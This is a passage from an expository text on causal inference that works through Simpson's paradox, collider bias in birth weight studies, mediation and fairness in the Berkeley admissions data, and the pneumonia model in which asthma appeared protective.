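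The test assumes that the treatment has the same causal effect in both datasets. If the trial enrolled healthier people who respond differently, the estimates could disagree without any confounding. The estimates could also agree despite confounding, because the trial may be too small to reveal a difference, or because confounding may raise the observational estimate in some groups and lower it in others. The test could not be used to answer Fisher's question, because no trial could assign people at random to decades of smoking.

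## When to adjust, in kidney stone treatment and infant deaths

Nobody had measured Fisher's supposed cancer genotype, so researchers couldn't adjust for it. Even when researchers have data on a third variable, they have to decide whether to adjust for it, and the decision can change the sign of the result. In Simpson's paradox, two variables are correlated in one direction in a whole group and in the opposite direction in every subgroup. The paradox is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951.

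### Stone size and the choice of operation

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared 350 kidney stone patients who had open surgery with 350 who had keyhole surgery, which removes the stone through a small incision. A treatment counted as a success if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months.

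| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Keyhole surgery had a higher success rate overall, but open surgery did better for both small and large stones. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) explains that doctors knew the size of the stones and tended to give the less invasive treatment to the easier cases. They chose open surgery for 77% of the patients with large stones and only 24% of those with small ones. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, so open surgery's overall success rate was lower partly because it was used for more of the hard cases.

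Stone size is therefore a common cause of treatment and success, and the back-door criterion requires adjusting for it. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the adjustment formula gives:

- open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 ≈ 83%
- keyhole surgery: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 ≈ 78%

The two success rates have almost exactly swapped. *A causation coefficient and taxonomy of correlation/causation relationships* (2017) uses coefficients to express the same change. Open surgery and success have a correlation of −0.057 in the records, but if stone size affects both, the corresponding coefficient for an intervention is 0.068.

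The reversal looks like a contradiction only if one reads the percentages as effects. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows why effects cannot reverse in this way. Let τ₁ and τ₀ be the average effects of open surgery, compared with keyhole surgery, on patients with small and large stones, and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of patients in those two groups. The average effect on everyone is then:

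τ = π₁τ₁ + π₀τ₀

If τ₁ and τ₀ are both positive, so is τ. The difference in raw success rates can still be negative, because each treatment's rate weights the subgroups by its own mix of patients.

### How much the kidney stone data can support

The adjusted difference of about 5 percentage points, though often used in teaching, could be due entirely to chance. Only 80 patients with large stones had keyhole surgery, and a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favor of keyhole surgery to 12 points in favor of open surgery.

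*Confounding*, an online essay by the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon may be another common cause, since it could influence both the choice of operation and its result. The year of treatment is also a candidate, because the operations took place between 1972 and 1985, and both surgical practice and the mix of operations could have changed over that time. After adjustment for stone size, keyhole surgery fails about 1.3 times as often as open surgery, which corresponds to an E-value of only about 2.

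The category "open surgery" also covers several operations. *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (Loukas and Chung, 2023) lists them by type but leaves out ureterolithotomy, the removal of a stone from the ureter, because of gaps in the data on stone size. Subtracting the paper's counts from the usual table leaves 43 operations, all successful and in the row for small stones. Without these 43, open surgery succeeded in 38 of 44 cases with small stones (86.4%), compared with 86.7% for keyhole surgery, so open surgery loses its advantage for small stones. The adjusted success rates become 79% for open surgery and 77% for keyhole surgery.

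Whether to include the 43 operations depends on whether those patients could have had keyhole surgery instead. If they couldn't, their results are little help in choosing between the two methods. Adjusting for stone size would not solve this, because a small stone in the ureter may be a different problem from a small stone in the kidney.

Patients in 1986 also had a third option, shock waves from outside the body that break stones into pieces small enough to pass. In Loukas and Chung's table, this treatment succeeded for 98% of small stones and 81% of large ones. Charig and colleagues estimated that it cost the National Health Service about half as much as open surgery.

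### The same counts with blood pressure as the third variable

Pearl has used blood pressure to show that the same kind of reversal can call for the opposite approach. Suppose the counts stay the same, but the keyhole column describes patients who took a drug and the open surgery column describes patients who did not. A coin toss decided who took the drug. "Success" now means recovery from an illness, "small stones" means low blood pressure after treatment, and "large stones" means high blood pressure after treatment.

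Blood pressure is now a mediator, as fitness was in the runners' table, so the raw comparison is the right one for the total effect. The drug raises recovery from 78% to 83%. Adjusting for blood pressure would give 78% with the drug and 83% without it, which might lead a doctor to withhold a helpful treatment.

The drug works partly by lowering blood pressure. With it, 77% of patients end up with low pressure, compared with 25% without it. If the drug did nothing else, recovery rates would stay at 93% for low pressure and 73% for high pressure, and overall recovery would rise to:

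0.931 × 0.771 + 0.730 × 0.229 ≈ 88.5%

The actual recovery rate with the drug is 82.6%. If nothing else affects both blood pressure and recovery, some other action of the drug, such as a toxic side effect, must lower the recovery rate by about 6 percentage points. A chemist trying to make the drug less toxic would be interested in that reduction, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs its total effect. The doctor also can't know in advance what a patient's blood pressure will be after treatment, whereas a surgeon can measure a kidney stone before operating.

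The rule that effects cannot reverse still holds, but only for subgroups whose membership does not depend on treatment. Many of the patients who had low blood pressure with the drug would have had high blood pressure without it. The treated and untreated patients in the low-pressure row are therefore different kinds of people, even though the coin toss made the two groups similar overall.

The estimate of the side effect depends on an assumption that the coin toss does not guarantee. Suppose good general health lowers blood pressure and also helps people recover. Patients who had low blood pressure without the drug would tend to be healthier than those who needed the drug to lower it, so the drug would look more toxic than it is. Blood pressure would be a collider between the drug and general health. Epidemiologists have argued for decades about a real case with this structure.

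### Low birth weight and mothers who smoke

Babies of mothers who smoke are more likely to have low birth weight and more likely to die. But the epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy found that among low-weight babies, those of smokers died less often than those of nonsmokers, as *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* recounts. Above about 3,000 grams, the smokers' babies died more often. The birth weight paradox differs slightly from Simpson's paradox, since the correlation reverses in only some subgroups rather than in all.

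The finding led some researchers to doubt that smoking during pregnancy was harmful. According to *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death*, Hernández-Díaz and colleagues showed in 2006 that collider bias could explain it. Their explanation uses these arrows:

- smoking → birth weight
- smoking → death
- birth defect → birth weight
- birth defect → death

Low birth weight may itself cause death, but the explanation doesn't require this. It works with any unmeasured cause of both low weight and death, such as birth defects or possibly malnutrition.

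*The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele's account of how the bias arises. If a low-weight baby's mother smokes, smoking is a likely reason for the low weight. If she doesn't, something else must be responsible, possibly a birth defect or malnutrition, which are much more dangerous. A comparison of only low-weight babies is therefore biased, because the non-smokers' babies have more of these other problems.

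In the following invented numbers, smoking raises the risk of death by half for babies with and without defects. It also doubles the number of low-weight babies, but has no effect on the number of defects. Birth weight itself has no effect on death.

| | Smokers' babies | Deaths | Nonsmokers' babies | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight, defect | 500 | 150 (30%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Low weight, no defect | 9,500 | 57 (0.6%) | 4,500 | 18 (0.4%) |
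| All low weight | 10,000 | 207 (2.1%) | 5,000 | 118 (2.4%) |
| Higher weight, defect | 500 | 150 (30%) | 500 | 100 (20%) |
| Higher weight, no defect | 89,500 | 537 (0.6%) | 94,500 | 378 (0.4%) |
| All babies | 100,000 | 894 (0.9%) | 100,000 | 596 (0.6%) |

Among all babies, defects are equally common in both groups, at 1%, and the raw comparison correctly shows that smoking raises the risk of death by half. Among low-weight babies, 5% of the smokers' babies and 10% of the nonsmokers' babies have a defect, because smoking adds 5,000 babies without defects to the low-weight group. These babies are at much lower risk than those with defects, so they reduce the average death rate among smokers' low-weight babies without making any baby safer.

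In the causal graph, conditioning on birth weight opens the path smoking → birth weight ← birth defect → death. Also conditioning on birth defects blocks it again. In the table, smoking is likewise harmful among low-weight babies both with and without a defect. Estimating the total effect of smoking requires leaving out both variables. Estimating the effect that doesn't go through birth weight requires adjusting for both, but data on birth defects may not be available.

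Randomizing smoking would not remove this problem, because the imbalance in defects appears only after the researcher selects babies by weight. Randomization would make defects equally common among smokers' and nonsmokers' babies overall, but in the table they already are. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collider stratification bias II* that an estimate with this bias does not describe a causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced the data.

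### Whether the bias is large enough

The graph shows that birth weight can produce a misleading comparison, but not whether the bias is strong enough to reverse the real one. Suppose that smoking multiplies every baby's risk of death by θ and a defect multiplies it by k. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of low-weight babies with a defect among smokers and nonsmokers. The ratio of the two death rates among low-weight babies is then:

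RR = θ × [1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

In the table, θ is 1.5, k is 50, p₁ is 5% and p₀ is 10%, so the ratio is 1.5 × 3.45 / 5.9, or about 0.88. With the other numbers fixed, smokers' babies appear better off only if k exceeds 21. The ratio cannot fall below 1.5 × 5% / 10% = 0.75, however deadly the defect is.

If smoking did less harm apart from lowering birth weight, much weaker causes of low weight would be enough to produce a reversal. If it affected death only by lowering birth weight, θ would be 1 among babies of the same weight, and any defect that raised the risk at all would make smokers' low-weight babies appear safer. The size of the bias depends on how common and how deadly the other causes of low weight are.

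Researchers have had a similar dispute about the "obesity paradox", in which obese patients with certain diseases survive longer than other patients. According to *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*, Sperrin and colleagues calculated that collider bias was too small to explain the large differences found in studies. Their calculation is a good reason not to treat a collider in a graph as a sufficient explanation. But it doesn't settle the case of birth weight, where the unmeasured causes may include defects that kill a large share of the babies who have them.

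Death rates cross in the same way when researchers compare twins with single babies, first-time mothers with other mothers, or women with high blood pressure in pregnancy with other women. This makes a special protective effect of smoking less plausible. The collider explanation can also account for these comparisons if each factor tends to produce small babies who are healthier than babies who are small for other reasons.

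Some epidemiologists instead blame the way death rates are calculated, especially in comparisons by length of pregnancy. A conventional rate divides deaths among babies born in a given week of pregnancy by the number of births in that week. The fetuses-at-risk approach divides by all pregnancies still continuing, and the curves no longer cross. Similarly, dividing the deaths of low-weight babies in the invented table by all babies in each group gives 207 per 100,000 for smokers and 118 for nonsmokers, and the apparent advantage of smoking disappears.

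*Towards a unified perinatal theory* attributes the crossing to the timing of births. In high-risk groups, births become frequent earlier in pregnancy, so a larger proportion of the early babies are otherwise healthy, and a smaller proportion of them die. This seems closer to the collider explanation than the terminology suggests. In both explanations, a larger proportion of the small or early babies in the high-risk group have no other serious problems. Changing the denominator avoids the misleading comparison, but it doesn't estimate what smoking would do to a baby whose weight stayed the same.

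That kind of question can matter to doctors treating preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. They often deliver the baby early to prevent a stillbirth, but early delivery has its own risks, so they would like to know how much of the danger comes from early delivery and how much from the disease. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* describes the same difficulty as with smoking. When researchers separate the two, the direct effect of preeclampsia appears to protect babies.

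### Reversals that may not involve confounding

Pearl treats Simpson's paradox as a symptom of confounding and holds that finding the right causal graph resolves it. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, argue that this account does not cover every case. Their broad definition of "confounding" includes adjusting for a collider, and failing to adjust for a mediator when one wants a direct effect. The stone size and birth weight examples both fit this definition. The paper also defines Simpson's paradox broadly, to include correlations that appear or disappear in subgroups.

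Dong and colleagues give an example with selfish and altruistic individuals in two groups. Selfish individuals average more offspring than altruists in both groups, with 4 versus 3 in group A and 2 versus 1 in group B. Overall, however, altruists average more, with 2.6 versus 2.4, because 80% of the altruists are in group A and 80% of the selfish individuals are in group B. Dong and colleagues suppose that this uneven split arose by chance, through genetic drift, so no common cause or collider is responsible.

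Whether this is confounding depends on the definition. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999), in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference*, say that confounding is present when the comparison group's outcome differs from what the treated group's outcome would have been without treatment. Random differences between groups can therefore confound even a randomized experiment. By this definition, the drift example involves confounding, and the usual remedy of adjusting for group works. Half of all individuals are in each group, so the adjusted averages are 3 offspring for the selfish and 2 for altruists.

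Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the split. Each group has 1,000 members, and if each member had joined a group independently of the trait, a gap between 20% and 80% selfish would be about 27 standard errors. Dong and colleagues dismiss another philosopher's example, about marbles in two bags, because it requires a similarly improbable accident. A few founders could easily have been mostly altruists by chance and passed the trait on to their descendants. Being born in group A rather than group B would then affect an individual's chance of being altruistic, so group would be an ordinary common cause of the trait and the number of offspring.

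Dong and colleagues' example of a drifting series is harder to classify. Researchers measure the heights of 20 American children and the mathematical knowledge of 20 Chinese children every year for six years, pairing the children by alphabetical order. The two measurements are uncorrelated within each year but strongly correlated over the whole period, because all the children grow and learn. Dong and colleagues reject the year as a common cause because, they argue, time is not a cause. They attribute the correlation to the dependence of each child's measurement on the same child's measurement the year before.

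Comparing children within the same year removes the correlation, whether or not one calls the year a cause. Yule couldn't make such a comparison for marriages and deaths because he had only one pair of figures for each year. With data like his, an analyst has to model how each series changes over time, and a three-variable graph with an instruction to adjust for one variable isn't enough.

Dong and colleagues also discuss a milder puzzle caused by the choice of measure. In an invented study of a dangerous treatment, 45 of 50 treated men and 30 of 50 untreated men die, as do 30 of 100 treated women and 10 of 100 untreated women. The odds ratio is 6.0 for men and 3.9 for women, but 2.75 for everyone together. Sex doesn't confound the comparison, because the treated and untreated groups contain the same proportion of men. The overall difference in risk is 23 points, which lies between the 30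 points for men and the 20 for women, as one would expect.

The odds ratio is "non-collapsible": the overall odds ratio need not be an average of the subgroup odds ratios. A researcher who treats any change in the odds ratio after adjustment as evidence of confounding will therefore sometimes find confounding where there is none. Hernán, Clayton and Keiding note that earlier explanations of Simpson's paradox invoked both confounding and non-collapsibility, and they warn against analyzing such problems without considering the causal context.

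The strongest counterexample is about total cholesterol, which combines a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). In the invented data, half of the people have cardiovascular disease, whether their total cholesterol is low or high. Among people with low HDL, the rate is 57% for those with low total cholesterol and 62% for those with high. Among people with high HDL, the rates are 40% and 44%. Total cholesterol is therefore correlated with disease only within the HDL subgroups.

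HDL is part of total cholesterol by definition, so it is not a common cause, a mediator or a collider here. The effect of raising the total is also unclear until someone says which kind of cholesterol would rise. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes a similar objection to asking about the effect of body mass index, since diet, exercise and surgery can all lower it but may affect health differently. Comparing people with the same HDL gives a usable answer, because any difference in their total must come from LDL. But that answer is about LDL, and a researcher could get it more directly by measuring LDL.

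## Berkeley admissions and which causal path the question concerns

A doctor choosing a treatment usually needs to know its total effect. Someone who asks whether a university discriminates against women may care about only part of the effect of sex on admission, and people who agree on the causal graph can still disagree about which part.

### Applications for the fall of 1973

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, examined 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (35%). If it had admitted both groups at the overall rate of 41%, about 277 more women would have gotten in, and a shortfall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

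Individual departments mostly decide whom to admit, so the researchers looked for the ones responsible. They could test 85 of the 101 departments, since the rest had no women applicants or had rejected nobody. Only four had admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, while six had admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. A few results like these are likely by chance in 85 tests.

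Most of the gap came from where people applied. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to reject more of their applicants of either sex. *A First Course in Causal Inference* gives the counts for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
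| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

About half of the men and 7% of the women applied to department A or B, where most applicants got in. Within departments, men's and women's admission rates differ little, except in A, which admitted women at a significantly higher rate than men.

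Bickel and colleagues also calculated how many women each department would have admitted if it had accepted men and women at the same rate. Across the campus this came to 1,433, which was 60 fewer than the actual number. In each of the four previous years the difference was at most 25 women in either direction, which is consistent with chance. The researchers concluded that the admissions committees "seem quite fair on the whole" and attributed the overall gap to earlier stages of education, which had steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields.

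### Total, direct and indirect effects

The usual causal graph for this case has two paths from sex to admission:

- sex → department → admission
- sex → admission

Department is a mediator. The total effect of sex on admission includes an indirect effect, which goes through department, and a direct effect, which does not.

Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *Mediation*, define these effects through imaginary experiments. In one, everybody applies to the same department, and a coin toss decides which sex each person reports on the form. The difference in admission rates is the controlled direct effect, and each department has its own. But a would-be engineer who had to apply to the history department would look strange to the committee whichever sex they reported. For the natural direct effect, people therefore apply where they would have applied normally, and only the sex on the form changes.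 For the natural indirect effect, the sex on the form stays the same, but people apply to the departments they would have chosen had they been of the other sex.

If the variables have no hidden common causes, one can calculate both natural effects from ordinary admission rates. For a change from male to female, with d standing for a department, they are:

direct effect = Σ_d [P(admitted | female, d) − P(admitted | male, d)] P(d | male)

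indirect effect = Σ_d P(admitted | male, d) [P(d | female) − P(d | male)]

Bickel and colleagues invented a university with two departments, machismatics and social warfare, which makes the calculation easy:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Social warfare | 50 of 150 (33%) | 150 of 450 (33%) |
| Both | 250 of 550 (45.5%) | 250 of 650 (38.5%) |

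Each department treats men and women alike, so the direct effect is zero. The total effect is 38.5 − 45.5 = −7 percentage points. To get the indirect effect, we apply the men's admission rates to the women's choices. About 31% of the women chose machismatics and 69% chose social warfare, which gives 0.50 × 0.31 + 0.33 × 0.69 ≈ 38.5%. The indirect effect is therefore also −7 points and accounts for the whole gap.

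The result is similar for Berkeley's six largest departments. If women had been admitted at the men's rates, department by department, 30.2% of them would have gotten in, almost exactly the 30.4% who did. The indirect effect is thus about −14 percentage points, again the whole gap.

The direct effect favors women in each of three averages, but its size depends on whose choices of department we use. It is 0.1 percentage points if everyone applies where the women did, and 7 points if everyone applies where the men did. The second figure is larger because many more men chose department A. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weight the departments by all their applicants and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women.

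An average can also hide opposite biases. If machismatics admitted 250 men and 50 women, and social warfare admitted 200 women and no men, the total number of women admitted would be exactly what Bickel and colleagues' method predicts for a fair university. They pointed this out, and it is a good reason to also look at each department separately.

### Whether the path through department counts

*Fair Enough?* (2023) observes that we cannot determine from the causal structure whether the path through department is fair. That depends on whether we are asking about the admissions committees' conduct or women's access to the university.

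There are good reasons to leave the path out of a question about the committees. A committee chooses among its department's applicants and has little control over who applies. In the invented university, the two committees could close the overall gap only by admitting women at higher rates than men in the same department. American courts also ask about the direct effect. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court said the central question was whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and "everything else had been the same". Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* notes that such lawsuits do not target the effect of sex on qualifications or the effect of qualifications on hiring.

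Blaming the wrong people can also do harm. Bickel and colleagues feared that federal agencies might use the overall admission rates to justify withholding research money from Berkeley, which would have hurt its women students too.

But an applicant who wants to study at Berkeley also has reason to care about the total effect. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) grants that applicants have some choice over where they apply, but points out that outside influences affect that choice. A woman might avoid a department because it has a reputation for treating women badly, and her choice would then partly reflect the department's own conduct. *Lecture 10*, from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, makes a similar point about pay. Comparing men and women with the same hours and experience leaves out why women work fewer hours and have less experience, and discrimination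 may well be part of the reason.

Pearl and Mackenzie reply that whatever kept women out of technical fields was outside Berkeley's control, so it would not count as discrimination by the university. This is reasonable for the arrow from sex to department, at least if the university did nothing to discourage women. It does not cover the arrow from department to admission, which depends on how many places each department has.

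In the invented university, each department has 600 applicants, but machismatics has 300 places and social warfare has 200. If the university moved 50 places from machismatics to social warfare, each department would admit 250 of its 600 applicants, or 42%. Men and women would then have the same overall admission rate, even though applicants had chosen the same departments and committees had treated men and women as before.

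A university might have good reasons not to do this. Bickel and colleagues suggest that students in the humanities and social sciences took longer to finish, which left less room for new ones, and that weaker job prospects may have contributed. Still, anyone asking whether Berkeley's funding puts women at a disadvantage has to include the path through department, because funding would have its effect along that path. The finding that committees were fair does not answer this question. Bickel and colleagues acknowledged that their judgment did not deal with "politically or morally defined null hypotheses".

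### Kruskal's objection

Even someone interested only in the committees has to worry about hidden common causes of department and admission. William Kruskal, a prominent statistician at the University of Chicago, raised this problem in a letter to Bickel, which Pearl and Mackenzie describe. Kruskal imagined two departments that admit all men from within the state and all women from outside it, and reject everyone else. Applied to machismatics and social warfare, this rule could produce the following numbers:

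| | In-state men admitted | Out-of-state men admitted | In-state women admitted | Out-of-state women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machismatics | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Social warfare | 50 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 | 150 of 150 |

Each department's admission rates for men and women are the same as before, so a comparison within departments still shows no discrimination. But every applicant would have gotten the opposite decision by reporting the other sex. Of the 1,200 applicants, 650 live in the state, so 54% would get in if everyone applied as a man and 46% if everyone applied as a woman, a direct effect of −8 points.

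In Pearl and Mackenzie's graph of the objection, state of residence affects both department and admission. Department is then a collider between sex and state, as birth weight was between smoking and birth defects. A comparison within departments is therefore biased unless it also adjusts for state.

The numbers above do not quite fit that graph, which treats sex and state as independent among all applicants, because 62% of the women and only 45% of the men live in the state. But the problem can also arise when sex is independent of the other variable. Suppose that half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women are well prepared in mathematics. An engineering department gets applications from 400 well-prepared and 400 poorly prepared men, but from 300 well-prepared and only 100 poorly prepared women. It admits 60% of the well-prepared men and 50% of the well-prepared women, and 20% of the poorly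 prepared men and 10% of the poorly prepared women. Overall it admits 40% of each sex. The department discriminates against women at both levels of preparation, but the overall rates hide this because its women applicants are better prepared on average.

Bickel and colleagues assumed that men and women who apply to the same field are equally qualified. They conceded that this was not true in general, and named preparation in mathematics as one of the main differences. Test scores and college grades could have helped check the assumption within departments, but Bickel and colleagues saw enormous practical difficulties in using them.

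In his reply to Kruskal, Bickel argued that adjusting for department, the unit that makes the decision, differs from adjusting for state of residence, a criterion the decision might depend on. This distinction helps identify who is responsible, but it does not make the comparison valid, because in Kruskal's example each department's admission rates look fair even though the department discriminates.

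Bickel also wrote, "I see a nonstatistical question here: What do we mean by bias?" That fairly describes the disagreement over the path through department, but Kruskal's objection applies even if everyone agrees that bias means a direct effect of sex on the committee's decision.

### What the data can show about the direct effect

Kruskal called the problem "perhaps insoluble". Pearl and Mackenzie say that causal graphs have since solved it. The graphs do show which variables an analyst would need to adjust for, but someone still has to think of those variables and measure them.

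Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, work out what one can learn without doing so. They allow any hidden common cause of department and admission, but assume that sex shares no hidden cause with either and that the way applications entered the data did not distort it. A graph with no direct arrow from sex to admission can then produce the data if every department d satisfies this inequality:

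max_s P(d, admitted | s) + max_s P(d, rejected | s) ≤ 1

Here s is male or female, and each maximum is the larger of the two sexes' values. For example, P(d, admitted | female) is the share of all female applicants who applied to department d and were admitted. Among the six largest departments, C has the highest sum, at 0.11 + 0.21 = 0.32. This is far below 1, so the data are compatible with no direct effect.

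They are also compatible with a very large one. Bhadane and colleagues give the range within which the controlled direct effect must lie. For department A, the limits are:

- lower limit: P(A, admitted | female) + P(A, rejected | male) − 1 = 0.05 + 0.12 − 1 ≈ −0.84
- upper limit: 1 − P(A, rejected | female) − P(A, admitted | male) = 1 − 0.01 − 0.19 ≈ 0.80

If everyone had applied to department A, being a woman might have lowered the chance of admission by as much as 84 percentage points or raised it by as much as 80. The range is so wide because only 6% of the women and 31% of the men applied there, and the data don't show how the others would have done. Bhadane and colleagues conclude that whether the admissions were fair is "undecidable" from these data.

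The extremes of this range are possible but hard to believe, like the four-state genotype that could explain away the link between smoking and cancer. People would have noticed a committee that followed Kruskal's rule. Differences in preparation are much more plausible, and they could have affected many departments in the same direction. The roughly equal admission rates for men and women within departments are therefore decent evidence against severe discrimination by the committees, but they don't rule out a moderate amount.

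Researchers could get better evidence by sending departments fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's sex. This experiment would measure the direct effect of sex on admission for applications like those. Kruskal doubted that any purely observational study could clear Berkeley of discrimination. According to Pearl and Mackenzie, no lawsuit or federal investigation ever followed.

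### Marking paths as acceptable

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have proposed several ways to make the choice of path explicit, some of which Bhadane and colleagues review. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, requires that a person would have had the same chance of a given decision if their sex had been different. In this comparison, everything that sex affects changes too. The criterion therefore compares a woman who applied to social warfare with the man she would have been, who might well have applied to machismatics.

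This definition counts both paths, and in the simple Berkeley graph it requires equal overall admission rates for men and women. The invented university therefore fails it, even though neither department discriminates. In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues offer a second version, with Berkeley in mind, that keeps each person's department unchanged, and the invented university satisfies it.

Path-specific effects let the analyst choose which individual paths to treat as unfair. The analyst then calculates what would happen if a person's sex changed along those paths but kept its actual value along all others. If only the direct arrow is treated as unfair, the result is the natural direct effect.

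Kilbertus and colleagues, who also discussed Berkeley in 2017, classify variables rather than paths. They call a variable "resolving" if sex influences it in a way that one accepts as nondiscriminatory, and they object only to paths from sex to the decision that contain no resolving variable. If department is resolving, every path through it is acceptable. This can be too lenient if some women avoided a department because of its reputation while others preferred a different subject. An analyst who had data on people's reasons could use path-specific effects to accept the path through preference and reject the path through reputation.

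Somebody has to decide which causal paths are justified. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) includes this judgment in its definition of a bias as a direct causal effect that is considered unjustified. In a lawsuit, legislators and judges have already made part of the decision, though their wording can leave room for argument. For example, the EU's definition of direct sex discrimination compares people "in a comparable situation". *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), on EU law, describes the Berkeley result as conditional demographic parity, meaning roughly equal admission rates among people who applied to the same department. Comparing applicants within departments is right only if applicants to different departments are not in comparable situations.

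The law gives less guidance on how a university should divide places among its departments. If the administrators who set the budgets also decide whether the causal path through department is acceptable, they are judging their own work. Students and applicants therefore have good reason to want a say.

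## Asthma records and hospital markers in pneumonia prediction

As in the Berkeley case, a feature in a prediction model can affect the outcome along several causal paths, and the decision at hand may concern only one of them. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that said patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

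Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death from pneumonia described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, they are at much higher risk. A hospital that followed the rule might therefore have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

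### How asthma came to look protective

On this account, there are two causal paths from asthma to death:

- asthma → intensive care → death
- asthma → death

Asthma directly raises the risk of dying from pneumonia, but it also lowers that risk by leading to intensive care. Intensive care had the larger effect, so asthma lowered the risk overall. The correlation between asthma and lower risk is therefore causal, even though asthma itself does not protect the lungs.

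The records alone could not establish this graph. None of their 46 features showed whether a patient had received intensive care, so the explanation relies on knowing how hospitals treated asthmatics. The records also covered only hospitalized patients. If doctors admitted asthmatics with mild pneumonia but admitted others only when they were seriously ill, admission would be a collider between asthma and the severity of the pneumonia. Asthmatics in the hospital would then die less often even if intensive care did nothing, and the correlation would be at least partly spurious. The models could partly adjust for severity because the features included vital signs and laboratory tests. Randomizing care would show how much it reduced deaths, but Caruana and colleagues note that this is usually unethical.

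Suppose their explanation is right, and that apart from asthma only chance decides who gets intensive care. A group of hospitals might then have these invented records for 10,000 pneumonia patients:

| | Intensive care | Deaths | Ordinary care | Deaths | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 900 | 45 (5%) | 100 | 20 (20%) | 65 of 1,000 (6.5%) |
| No asthma | 900 | 36 (4%) | 8,100 | 810 (10%) | 846 of 9,000 (9.4%) |

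Asthma doubles the risk under ordinary care, yet asthmatics die less often overall. The overall rates are the right ones for an administrator forecasting deaths. If 2,000 asthmatics and 8,000 other patients arrive next year, and doctors treat them as before, about 130 asthmatics and 752 others will die, for a total of 882. A forecast that ignored asthma would be 911 deaths.

Now suppose the hospitals use the same rates to decide who gets intensive care. Asthmatics appear to be at lower risk, so all 1,800 places go to other patients. Deaths among asthmatics rise from 65 to 200, while deaths among the others fall from 846 to 792. In total, 81 more people die, because intensive care lowers the risk of death by 15 percentage points for asthmatics but only 6 for other patients.

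The forecast was accurate only as long as doctors kept giving asthmatics intensive care, but the hospitals used it to decide to stop that care. To allocate intensive care places, hospitals need to know the risk of death under each kind of care, P(death | do(care), asthma). The table's columns show this risk directly because chance decided which patients with the same asthma status received intensive care. In real records, the asthmatics in ordinary care might be those with the mildest pneumonia, so an analyst would also have to adjust for severity.

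Another difficulty is that the hospital records don't cover treatment at home. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that the original researchers assumed that patients who were very unlikely to die in the hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. This assumption clearly fails for asthmatics.

### Repairing a model that people can read

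The most accurate models in the 1990s project were neural networks, which combine features in ways people find hard to follow. The usual score for such models is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the networks scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77.

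The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients. The regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing just one weight. They also knew several ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy protects against pneumonia.

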